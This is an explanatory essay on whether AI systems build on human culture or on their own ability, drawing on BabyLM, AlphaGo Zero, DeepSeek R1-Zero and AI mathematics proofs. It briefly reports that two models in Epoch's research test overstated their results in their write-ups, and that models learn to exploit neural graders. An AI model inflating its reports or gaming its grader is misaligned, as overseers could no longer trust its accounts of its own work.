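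Specialists found both old and new material in the October proofs. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised his own trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. The model had used it to solve two problems that he thought could not be further apart, and he called both solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She said the model's proof of it cites a great deal of earlier work, often confusingly, but rests on a "completely new bizarre code" unlike those specialists had used.

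She also found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. Cumulative culture needs successors who can learn an improvement and build on it, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asked whether models could explain their strategies well enough to take part. People now do some of this explaining for the models. When three computer scientists published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network linking a set of points, they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

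### What is left of the cultural-technology view

Farrell makes an exception for anything the text contains "by implication". If "implication" means only the short inferences that the ladder example suggests, the proofs go well beyond it. A broader reading could in principle cover all these results, because every theorem follows from axioms that textbooks state, so a proof of VP ≠ VNP was already implicit in the training text. But on that reading human mathematicians don't discover anything either.

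A better reply for defenders is that Yiu and colleagues aimed their criticism at systems trained to predict text, and said that reinforcement learning comes closer to truth-seeking because the system acts and learns from what happens. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics well because a program can check whether a proof is right. The published proofs don't show how much of the models' ability came from each stage of training, so Gopnik may be right that predicting text is not enough. But that doesn't justify the broader claim that large language models only transmit culture, because the models people use are trained by both text prediction and reinforcement learning.

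Mathematics also requires no contact with the physical world. A model can't learn from text alone whether an untested alloy will crack, however well it reasons, so the proofs don't refute this part of Gopnik's argument.

### A method the models could not reinvent

AI research is a useful comparison because it depends on experiments, though a model can run them on a computer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

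The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models made their results sound better than they were in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully matching the technique, but they already knew of it, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from greater ability and how much from inherited knowledge.

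Owen and Bye note that AI systems can already write software for AI research, build datasets and tune a program to score better on a fixed measure. They see an obvious gap in the systems' ability to carry a research project from start to finish.

The weak result in Epoch's test is close to what Farrell and colleagues would have predicted. One possible reason for the contrast with mathematics is feedback. A proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid, while a training experiment is slow and its result may be partly luck. Another possible reason is that mathematicians publish their arguments almost in full, while papers rarely convey an experimenter's sense of which results to distrust or when to abandon an idea. Companies may be able to supply both kinds of experience through further training, so the weakness need not last. For now, according to the *Technical primer* from Britain's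 AI Security Institute, AI systems propose and test some of their own ideas in AI research, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Owen and Bye call their results early. Their test covered a single technique, and most human researchers would probably also have failed to invent it on request. The results suggest that AI's success with proofs doesn't automatically carry over to inventing research methods, but they don't establish a permanent limit.

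### Starting from culture, going beyond it and needing it

Three claims about these models are easily confused: that they started from human culture, that they can't go beyond it, and that they could not have managed without it. The evidence for the first is overwhelming. The models used Cantor's trick and Sauer's, and people had posed the problems and explained why they mattered. Tao (2026), a mathematician who has followed the AI results closely, argues that even the supply of good problems is limited. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach us nothing. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. If he is right, the models are using up good questions that mathematicians accumulated over generations, and solving those questions doesn't show that a model could replace them with new ones.

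Language models can find mathematical results and constructions that nobody had before, so in that sense they aren't limited to human culture in mathematics. A weaker version of that limit may hold in other fields, since the models in Epoch's test achieved at most 15% of the improvement that people had found.

Whether the models needed human culture is much harder to test, because taking away the human text would also take away their language, leaving nothing to compare. Programs can master board games without human examples by playing against themselves, but they start with complete rules and a clear way to win. Epoch's test resembles the stories of the stranded explorers. Epoch withheld one recent piece of human knowledge from able learners and gave them limited time to replace it. The models mostly failed, as Burke's party did, but neither case can show what the learners would have found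 with much more time.

Language models of different ages have nearly the same cultural inheritance. The models that struggled with teapots in 2023 had trained on much of the same mathematical literature as those that proved theorems in 2026, and human mathematicians had all of it. Developers did add new training material, including worked solutions by experts, but the main changes were probably in the models, their reinforcement learning and the computation they could use on each problem. Unlike the Tasmanians, who had the same kind of brain as the mainlanders but a much smaller toolkit, these models differed enormously in what they could do with much the same material, as the brainpower account would predict.

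Developers could test how much human writing a language model needs by training a modern one only on text from before a major discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. A model trained on text up to 1890, for instance, would have to find diagonalisation without Cantor's paper. Success would show that the model could do without one important step in human mathematics, though it would still have inherited everything before that step.

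## How much text a child needs and how much a model needs

A language model is trained on far more human writing than any person could read. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) rounds this up to 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times the child's 100 million.

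| Learner | Tokens | Approximate words | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 15,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 27 trillion | 270,000 |

A person reading 250 words a minute would need over 13 hours to read 200,000 words. At 200,000 words a day, reading GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would take about 3,000 years, and reading Llama 3's training text would take 150,000 years.

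These ratios suggest that models have very poor *data efficiency*, meaning they gain little skill from a given amount of text. But the ratios compare a child who learns one or two languages with a model that learns dozens, along with programming, law and chemistry. A fairer test is to give a model only as many words as a child gets and see what it learns.

### A competition with a child's word budget

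The BabyLM Challenge, which language researchers have run every year since 2023, limits how much text entrants can use to train a language model. The Strict track allows 100 million words, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. The organisers supply a mixture of film subtitles, children's books, simple encyclopedia articles and transcribed conversation, though entrants may now choose their own text.

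The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover reading comprehension (after some extra training on each task), everyday knowledge and tracking objects as they move between boxes. The organisers also check whether the words a model predicts poorly are the ones that slow human readers down, and whether it learns words in roughly the order children do.

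The best entries have mostly changed what the model has to predict. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, filled in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than predicting each token from the ones before it. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, trained on both tasks. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the smaller track mainly hid the words that were hardest for the model to guess. Many entrants also tried training on easy text before hard text, as schools do, but this seldom helped.

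| Learner | Training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2, largest version | about 1.5 trillion words | 84% |
| Individual adults | a lifetime of speech and reading | 89% |

The scores come from slightly different versions of the test, so differences of a point or two mean little. But a model trained on as much text as a child gets did about as well as one trained on 15,000 times as much. Most of the trillions of words in a large training run therefore seem unnecessary for learning common grammar.

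The human figure is the average for individual raters, which makes the models look somewhat better by comparison. The majority vote of 20 raters was right 96% of the time, and GPT-BERT made more than three times as many mistakes as the majority vote did.

The early winners could also train on the same text any number of times. Since 2025 the organisers have limited the total, counting repeats, to 1 billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, which usually means ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the larger track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new limit. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75%. Some of the earlier near-human performance may therefore have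 come from repetition on a scale that children don't get, since a child can go over a remembered conversation but doesn't hear everything ten times.

### What the small models don't learn

Small models do worse on grammar that children rarely hear. Suppose a child learns to turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" The rule could be to move the first "is" to the front or to move the "is" of the main clause, and both give the same result here. With "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake children hardly ever make. Chomsky and others argue that children hear too few sentences of this kind to work out the right rule, so they must be born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. Linguists call this the *poverty of the stimulus* argument.

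Researchers can test the argument with a neural network that lacks such a preference. If it learned the right rule from as much text as a child hears, that would show the text contains enough information, although children might still learn the rule another way. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) finds that small models have not done this. Networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not reliably follow the structural rule. On a newer test of the constructions in this debate, a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Even with 50 million words, it did barely better than chance on questions.

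By the age of five, children process grammar much like adults. Bazin and colleagues estimate that they have heard about 50 million words by then, though the yearly figures above would give only 10 to 35 million. The networks' failures don't prove that the preference for structure is inborn, since a better network might learn it from the same sentences. But the evidence doesn't show that language models have refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument.

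Everyday knowledge is a bigger weakness. One test measures whether a model rates a statement as more plausible in the right context, and guessing scores 50%. The best score in the larger 2026 track was 59.54%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten of the leading entries in the smaller track as of 8 September. These entries scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. The top entry came from an AI research system called Qiushi Engine, which carried out the project from reading the literature to running the experiments.

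Yang and colleagues suggest one reason a model can read relevant text without learning to use it. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, the model should predict "box" when the key's location comes up again. But it can get many such predictions right just by learning which words tend to occur near "key", so training does little to make it follow the story. Qiushi Engine's method hid more of the nearby clues, so the model had to use text from further back.

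### Sixty-one hours with one child

A child can see what words describe, such as a key going into a box. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network could learn from recordings of what one child saw and heard. A boy named Sam wore a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of his waking hours in that period.

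Their network had one part for images and another for transcribed speech. Training brought the representations of a video frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and pushed those of mismatched frames and words apart. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network gradually links the word to what those frames have in common. No one labeled the balls or marked where they were in the frames.

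The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from Sam's world. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, it was right about 35% of the time. The science writer Anna Mao adds that the network had trouble naming things in unfamiliar scenes. The results show that simple association can teach a fair number of object names from little experience, without a special mechanism for learning words. But the network didn't learn to talk, and most of its test words named things you can point at. Words like "because" and "yesterday" are harder to learn this way.

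Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. The experiment supports him for names of everyday objects, but it can't show how much less text a model would need for physics or history.

### Getting more out of the same text

Companies also want to improve data efficiency, because their computing power is growing faster than the supply of human text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The researchers trained larger models on the same 200 million tokens many times, with a stronger penalty to limit memorisation. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this combination could match the usual method with 5.17 times less text. Training one smaller model to imitate the group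 kept much of the benefit of averaging.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) increases how much a model learns from limited text by hiding random parts of the input. The model gets a slightly different version of a passage each time it is repeated, so it can't rely on having memorised it.

A fivefold saving is large for an engineer but small compared with a ratio of 110,000. It does suggest an advantage that word counts leave out, since a brain can do far more computation per word. Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a common but very uncertain estimate. By age 13 that comes to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100 million words. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six FLOP per adjustable number for each token, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion adjustable numbers, used about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The brain would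 be doing more than a thousand times as much computation per word, though most of it goes to seeing, moving and everything else a child does.

### Why children need less

Frank (2023) suggests in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children learn from less language because they already have some concepts, can connect words to what they see and hear, and learn by interacting with people. The idea that some of those concepts are inborn fits the brainpower account best. A new model has no inborn concepts and must get even its basic ways of learning from its training text. For example, large models can often work out a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and BabyLM entries don't reliably show the ability.

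Researchers can imitate an inborn bias by training a model on something else before human text. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues began with artificial languages made of nested and matching symbols, and their model needed a third fewer tokens overall to reach the same accuracy on human text as a model trained on that text alone. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) extends the idea to models that go on to learn English, Dutch and Chinese. Saving a third of the tokens suggests that a bias toward structure helps, but if inborn biases explain most of children's advantage, evolution must have given them much more than this one.

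Sight and action probably explain some of the missing everyday knowledge. A toddler who has knocked over many cups doesn't need to read that water spills. But BabyLM entrants who added pictures to the text have not beaten the organisers' own image-and-text models, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate track for such entries. Current methods may simply make poor use of pictures, and captioned photographs don't let a model handle objects. Blind children are a better test of how much language depends on sight. They learn grammar on nearly the usual schedule and use words like "look" sensibly, so sight can't be essential to children's efficiency with grammar, though touch and movement might be.

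If children learned language because adults tailored their speech to them, that would favour the cultural account. Parents in many societies speak slowly to small children, repeat themselves and talk about whatever the child is looking at. If the wording of this speech made learning easy, models should learn better from it than from other text. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Small GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP scores as those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which assembles child-scale training text in 45 languages, cites similarly mixed results for English, French and German. Children also learn to talk where adults seldom address them directly, as among the Tsimane of Bolivia.

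But a transcript loses much of what makes teaching useful. A mother who says "No, that's a goat" is correcting her own child's mistake, and the same words correct nothing in a model that never made it. Technology Networks describes a framework by the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues in which children learn quickly because they take an active part and combine information from several senses. In 2025, BabyLM tested a crude form of interaction by letting a larger model respond to a small one's attempts. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and the larger one graded the result. This worked fairly well, but not as well as ordinary training on human text. A grade is a poor substitute for a parent who can see what a child is trying to say, so the result is only weak evidence against the importance of teaching.

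A large part of the ratio comes from how much more a model has to learn. Suppose it learned everything that 1,000 specialists in different fields know, and each of them had heard and read 500 million words by middle age. That would be 500 billion words in total, and Llama 3 was trained on only about 22 times as many. The number of specialists is a guess, but the example shows how much the ratio depends on comparing one person's share of human knowledge with a library. It doesn't explain the gap that remains in BabyLM, where model and child get similar numbers of words. A 13-year-old can follow a novel, argue about its plot and do fractions, while a model trained on as many words struggles to keep track of what is in a box.

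### Languages that fit their learners

Culture may also contribute to children's efficiency by making languages easier to learn. In Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, people learned made-up names for 27 moving pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first names were random strings of syllables. Each person studied about half of the pictures with their names, then named all 27. The next person in the chain learned from those answers. Participants thought they were just trying to give the correct names, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

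Over ten such generations, the languages became much easier to learn, at first by becoming vaguer, with one word used for many pictures. In a second experiment, the researchers removed most of these duplicate names before passing the language on. The words then developed regular parts, though no participant had set out to design them. In one chain, the start of a word came to indicate the colour and the end the movement, so names for bouncing things tended to end in "-plo".

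In a random language, a learner has to memorise all 27 names, and someone who has studied 14 can't know the other 13. A fully regular language has only nine parts to learn, three each for shape, colour and movement. Fourteen well-chosen examples can easily cover them all, and the learner can then name pictures they haven't seen. The advantage grows with the size of the language. With ten shapes, ten colours and ten movements, a learner would need only 30 parts to form 1,000 names.

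Irregular names disappear because learners who haven't seen them guess something else, and the next learner learns that guess. Over many generations, the language comes to match the guesses learners tend to make. If real languages developed this way, a child's first guess about a new sentence is often right because earlier generations of children tended to guess the same. Some of the apparent inborn fit between a child's brain and language would then exist because language changed to fit the brain. The younger signers in Nicaragua made their sign language more regular than the one they had learned from, which suggests that real children also make language more regular as they learn it.

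The participants in the experiment already spoke a language, so they may have brought the idea of reusable word parts with them. It is also unclear how much of the gap between children and models this process explains, because models learn from the same human languages and benefit from the same regularity. Children gain an advantage only where a language fits human guesses better than a network's. The question rule may be one such case, since children favour the structural rule and small networks often don't.

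### What the gap says about the two accounts

When models and children get similar amounts of language, most of the remaining difference in how well they learn it seems to come from the learner. Giving models the kind of speech children hear has made little difference, while changing what the model has to predict, or how much computation it uses, has clearly helped. This favours the brainpower account over the idea that children learn quickly because adults choose their words well. The evidence is weaker on teaching as a whole, since nobody has yet taught a model the way a patient parent teaches a child.

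The comparison with trillions of tokens has more to do with culture, because a single model built to hold all the knowledge of a collective brain needs a great deal of text even if it learns well. The amount of text large models need therefore partly reflects how much knowledge people have accumulated together.

An inborn advantage in learning from few words would also be compatible with the cultural account. Boyd and colleagues would expect selection to produce a brain that can learn a whole language from 50 million words of other people's speech. The advantage would support Pinker over them only if it extended to problems that children solve without help. BabyLM can't test this, because everything its models learn comes from other people.

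## Machines that build on their own discoveries

AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, shows how far a machine can get without human examples. It learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge about the game that people have collected over thousands of years in proverbs, books and standard opening sequences.

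### Learning Go from the rules alone

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program with a single neural network. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. It starts from random numbers, so its first outputs are worthless. Training improves them by repeating four steps.

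1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, where the network estimates who is winning. The program adds that estimate to the running average for every move that led there.
2. The program plays the move that the simulations tried most often, with some randomness early in the game. It plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
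3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to how often the simulations tried each move, and its predictions of the winner come closer to the actual results.
4. The updated network plays 400 games against the best version so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

The simulations have to divide their time between moves that already look good and moves that might turn out to be better. For each move, the program calculates

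Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the total number of simulations so far, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The next simulation takes the move with the highest value. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. A favourite with P = 0.5 has had 60 of them and has a Q of 0.55, so its value is 0.55 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.63. A long shot with P = 0.1 has had only four and has a Q of 0.50, so its value is 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.70. The program tries the long shot next. The bonus shrinks with every try, so the move will soon drop out unless its results are good.

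Looking ahead in this way usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, which gives the network a slightly stronger player to learn from. Once it has learned those moves, the next simulations start from better guesses. The test in step 4 works much like the ratchet of cumulative culture, because it keeps improvements and discards most changes for the worse.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts, and its training took months.

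The score exaggerates the advantage of ignoring human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human expert games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but had started from human games.

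After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later rediscovered many of the corner sequences professionals play, then came to prefer new variations of its own. But it was slow to understand "ladders", long chains of forced captures that are among the first things people learn.

These results refute any claim that expert skill always depends on inherited knowledge, but they give less support to the idea that it comes from individual brilliance. A professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played as many games in its first three days as 27 such professionals would in their careers. It made up for its lack of inherited Go knowledge with far more experience than any person could have. Its designers also relied on decades of human research into neural networks and search.

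Human players then learned from the machines. *Machine culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues including Henrich and Derex, uses its title to mean culture that machines pass on or create. It cites research in which a strong Go program rated the decisions of professional players. Their decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but improved sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to play moves that neither earlier professionals nor AlphaGo had used.

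### Why Go makes this possible

Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games in which both players see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could work out the consequences of a move without error. Every game ended with a clear winner. A move took about 0.4 seconds, and a mistake harmed nobody. The opponent was always about as good as the program, so the games were never hopeless or too easy.

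Few of these conditions hold for the cook preparing bitter cassava. She can't simulate years of meals from a short list of rules, and at one trial a day, 4.9 million trials would take more than 13,000 years. A population of cooks can, in effect, run many trials at once, but then they need to share the results.

### Trial and error after reading the library

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so language models can learn mathematics partly the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a model called R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model received no worked examples of reasoning during this training. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format.

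Training then compared each answer with the other 15. If four of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct answers and less likely to write the wrong ones.

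Over 10,400 rounds, the model learned from about 5.3 million answers. Its success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how to do either at this stage. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its answers.

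But R1-Zero started from a model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained much mathematics, code and written reasoning, which let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some pages even contained answers by OpenAI's models. This start matters because each answer is scored against the average of its group, so if all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing. A network of random numbers would almost never write a correct solution, so it might practise for a very long time without improving. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because a game of Go has a winner even when both players are bad.

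R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read, and it switched between Chinese and English within a single answer. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek trained on several thousand examples of readable reasoning before doing more reinforcement learning. The examples made the model better at following instructions but lowered its score on the mathematics contest to 59%. Further training raised it to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. The drop still shows that human examples can make a model easier to use without making it better at solving problems.

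David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI should move much further in this direction. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that new systems will reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that the knowledge developers can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". A system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. If it had learned to reason from the thought of 5,000 years ago, it might explain physical events by spirits, and it would have to test its ideas against the world to correct this.

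Human ratings are limited in a similar way, because an expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it may reject a good idea that looks strange. Many Go players would have rejected AlphaGo's best-known moves. Silver and Sutton would rather reward a system for measurable results, such as a lower resting heart rate for someone who asks for health advice.

The mathematics results of 2026 fit their prediction well, though the models that produced them had also trained on human text. The argument is harder to apply where feedback is slow or easy to game. Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to grade R1-Zero's reasoning because, in their experience, a model learns to exploit such a grader. They consider writing especially difficult, since no simple rule can determine whether an essay is good. Heart rate is easier to measure, but a system trained only to lower it might give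 terrible advice.

### Learners that watch their predecessors

AlphaGo Zero improved on its own earlier versions, but human culture also passes through new learners who start with nothing. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether starting over in this way helps machines. In one task, a program had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to find coloured goals in the right order on a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of it. A third task was to find a short route through cities whose locations were partly hidden.

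In Cook and colleagues' experiments, a new learner could watch the best learner of the previous generation at work. It saw this predecessor all the time at first, then less and less often, and finally not at all. It was rewarded only for doing well at the task, not for copying. On all three tasks, the last generation did better than a single learner that had as much experience as all the generations together. When each generation trained a fresh network on the digit task, the second generation already beat a single learner that had trained for the length of five generations.

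A long life was a disadvantage because the single learner got stuck in habits it formed early. Cook and colleagues reduced this problem by wiping part of the network and letting it relearn. This helped even when the learner had no predecessor, and combining it with training over successive generations helped more. So part of the benefit of generations came from a fresh start and part from inheritance.

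In one version of the experiment, the researchers first taught the programs to learn from others by letting them watch a demonstrator that knew the answer but made mistakes. If it made too many, the programs never learned to use what they saw, but if it made too few, they relied on it and hardly explored, so later generations improved less. This fits the simulations by Muthukrishna and Henrich, in which culture accumulates only if individuals also learn for themselves. But the experiment used small puzzles whose answers the researchers had set. The researchers also chose the best learner for the next generation to watch, a choice that human apprentices have to make themselves.

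### When language models copy one another

Groups of language models can pass on text as well as behaviour. In 2024 Jérémy Perez and colleagues released software that simulates a population of models exchanging stories. Researchers can vary which models exchange stories and how each model combines the ones it receives. The team then ran a version of the game of telephone, in which each model rewrote or continued the previous one's text. The texts tended to drift towards certain typical forms regardless of the starting text, and the drift was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom.

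Copying can do more damage when models are trained on other models' output. In the same year, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written. Uncommon material disappeared first, and the later models wrote increasingly poor text. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data prevented most of the decline.

In another 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which a gift is worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. After each generation the more successful half survived, and newcomers could read the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet models became more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o models did not. The same rules of inheritance produced different cultures depending on the model, which is some evidence for the brainpower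 account.

In these studies, results seem to improve or decline depending on whether something outside the copying tests them. Cook's learners lost points for a wrong digit, and Vallinder and Hughes removed the less successful players. In the chains that only rewrote text, nothing favoured better versions over worse ones.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid that blows up

By 2026 companies were using large teams of AI agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. OpenAI gave one such team a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can ever "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

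OpenAI had asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to start from. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others. The winning group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

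The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, about 270 each, and could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's researchers also helped spread ideas. One of them, Dan Roberts, compared their role to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

This resembles the partly separate teams that have sometimes beaten fully connected groups in experiments with people. But OpenAI did not report giving the same problem to a smaller team with the same computing budget, and it switched to a better version of its model partway through. The single model that solved hundreds of other problems in October also shows that much can be done without a large team. The proof is therefore good evidence that 10,000 agents can work together, but much weaker evidence that solving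 the problem required them to.

People also disagree about where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using smooth forces to produce blowup in fluids without viscosity, and say they succeeded on 15 August. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He was suspicious when he heard OpenAI had taken it up, partly because he had been putting drafts into Codex.

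OpenAI started its project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the pair. It denies that its staff or agents saw their work before publication. In September it said it couldn't rule out that its models had improved partly through data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed. It later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly, which Buckmaster disputes. The official statement of the prize problem allows an outside force, so the agents might have tried one without a hint.

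If the agents took the idea from the Madrid mathematicians' papers, they were learning socially, as any researcher does. If they found it themselves, this is another case of multiple invention. Either way, the rumour was useful because OpenAI learned from it that the famous problems might now be within reach. Live Science quotes Terence Tao's worry that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if a company can use them first. That would leave both people and machines with less to build on.

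### A shared record for Fermat's Last Theorem

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described how a team of dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to write a Lean version since 2024. The agents finished their version in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

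The agents' proof follows a 1995 account of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), on Buzzard's blog. But the agents had to fill in the many details that human readers take for granted. Anthropic says people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

*姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article from the Chinese outlet 量子位, relays an account of the first attempt, in which the agents quickly proved some early results but lost track of the project and had trouble working together as it grew. Excluding routine parts, code from that attempt makes up only about 7% of the finished proof. The team recovered after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a map of what the agents have proved and what each remaining theorem depends on. Each entry also has a plain-language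 description, so agents can search for results and reuse them.

This case is more informative about the cultural account than Navier–Stokes is. The agents were capable from the beginning, but they got in one another's way until they had a good record of what the others had done. It isn't a controlled test, since other parts of the setup may also have changed.

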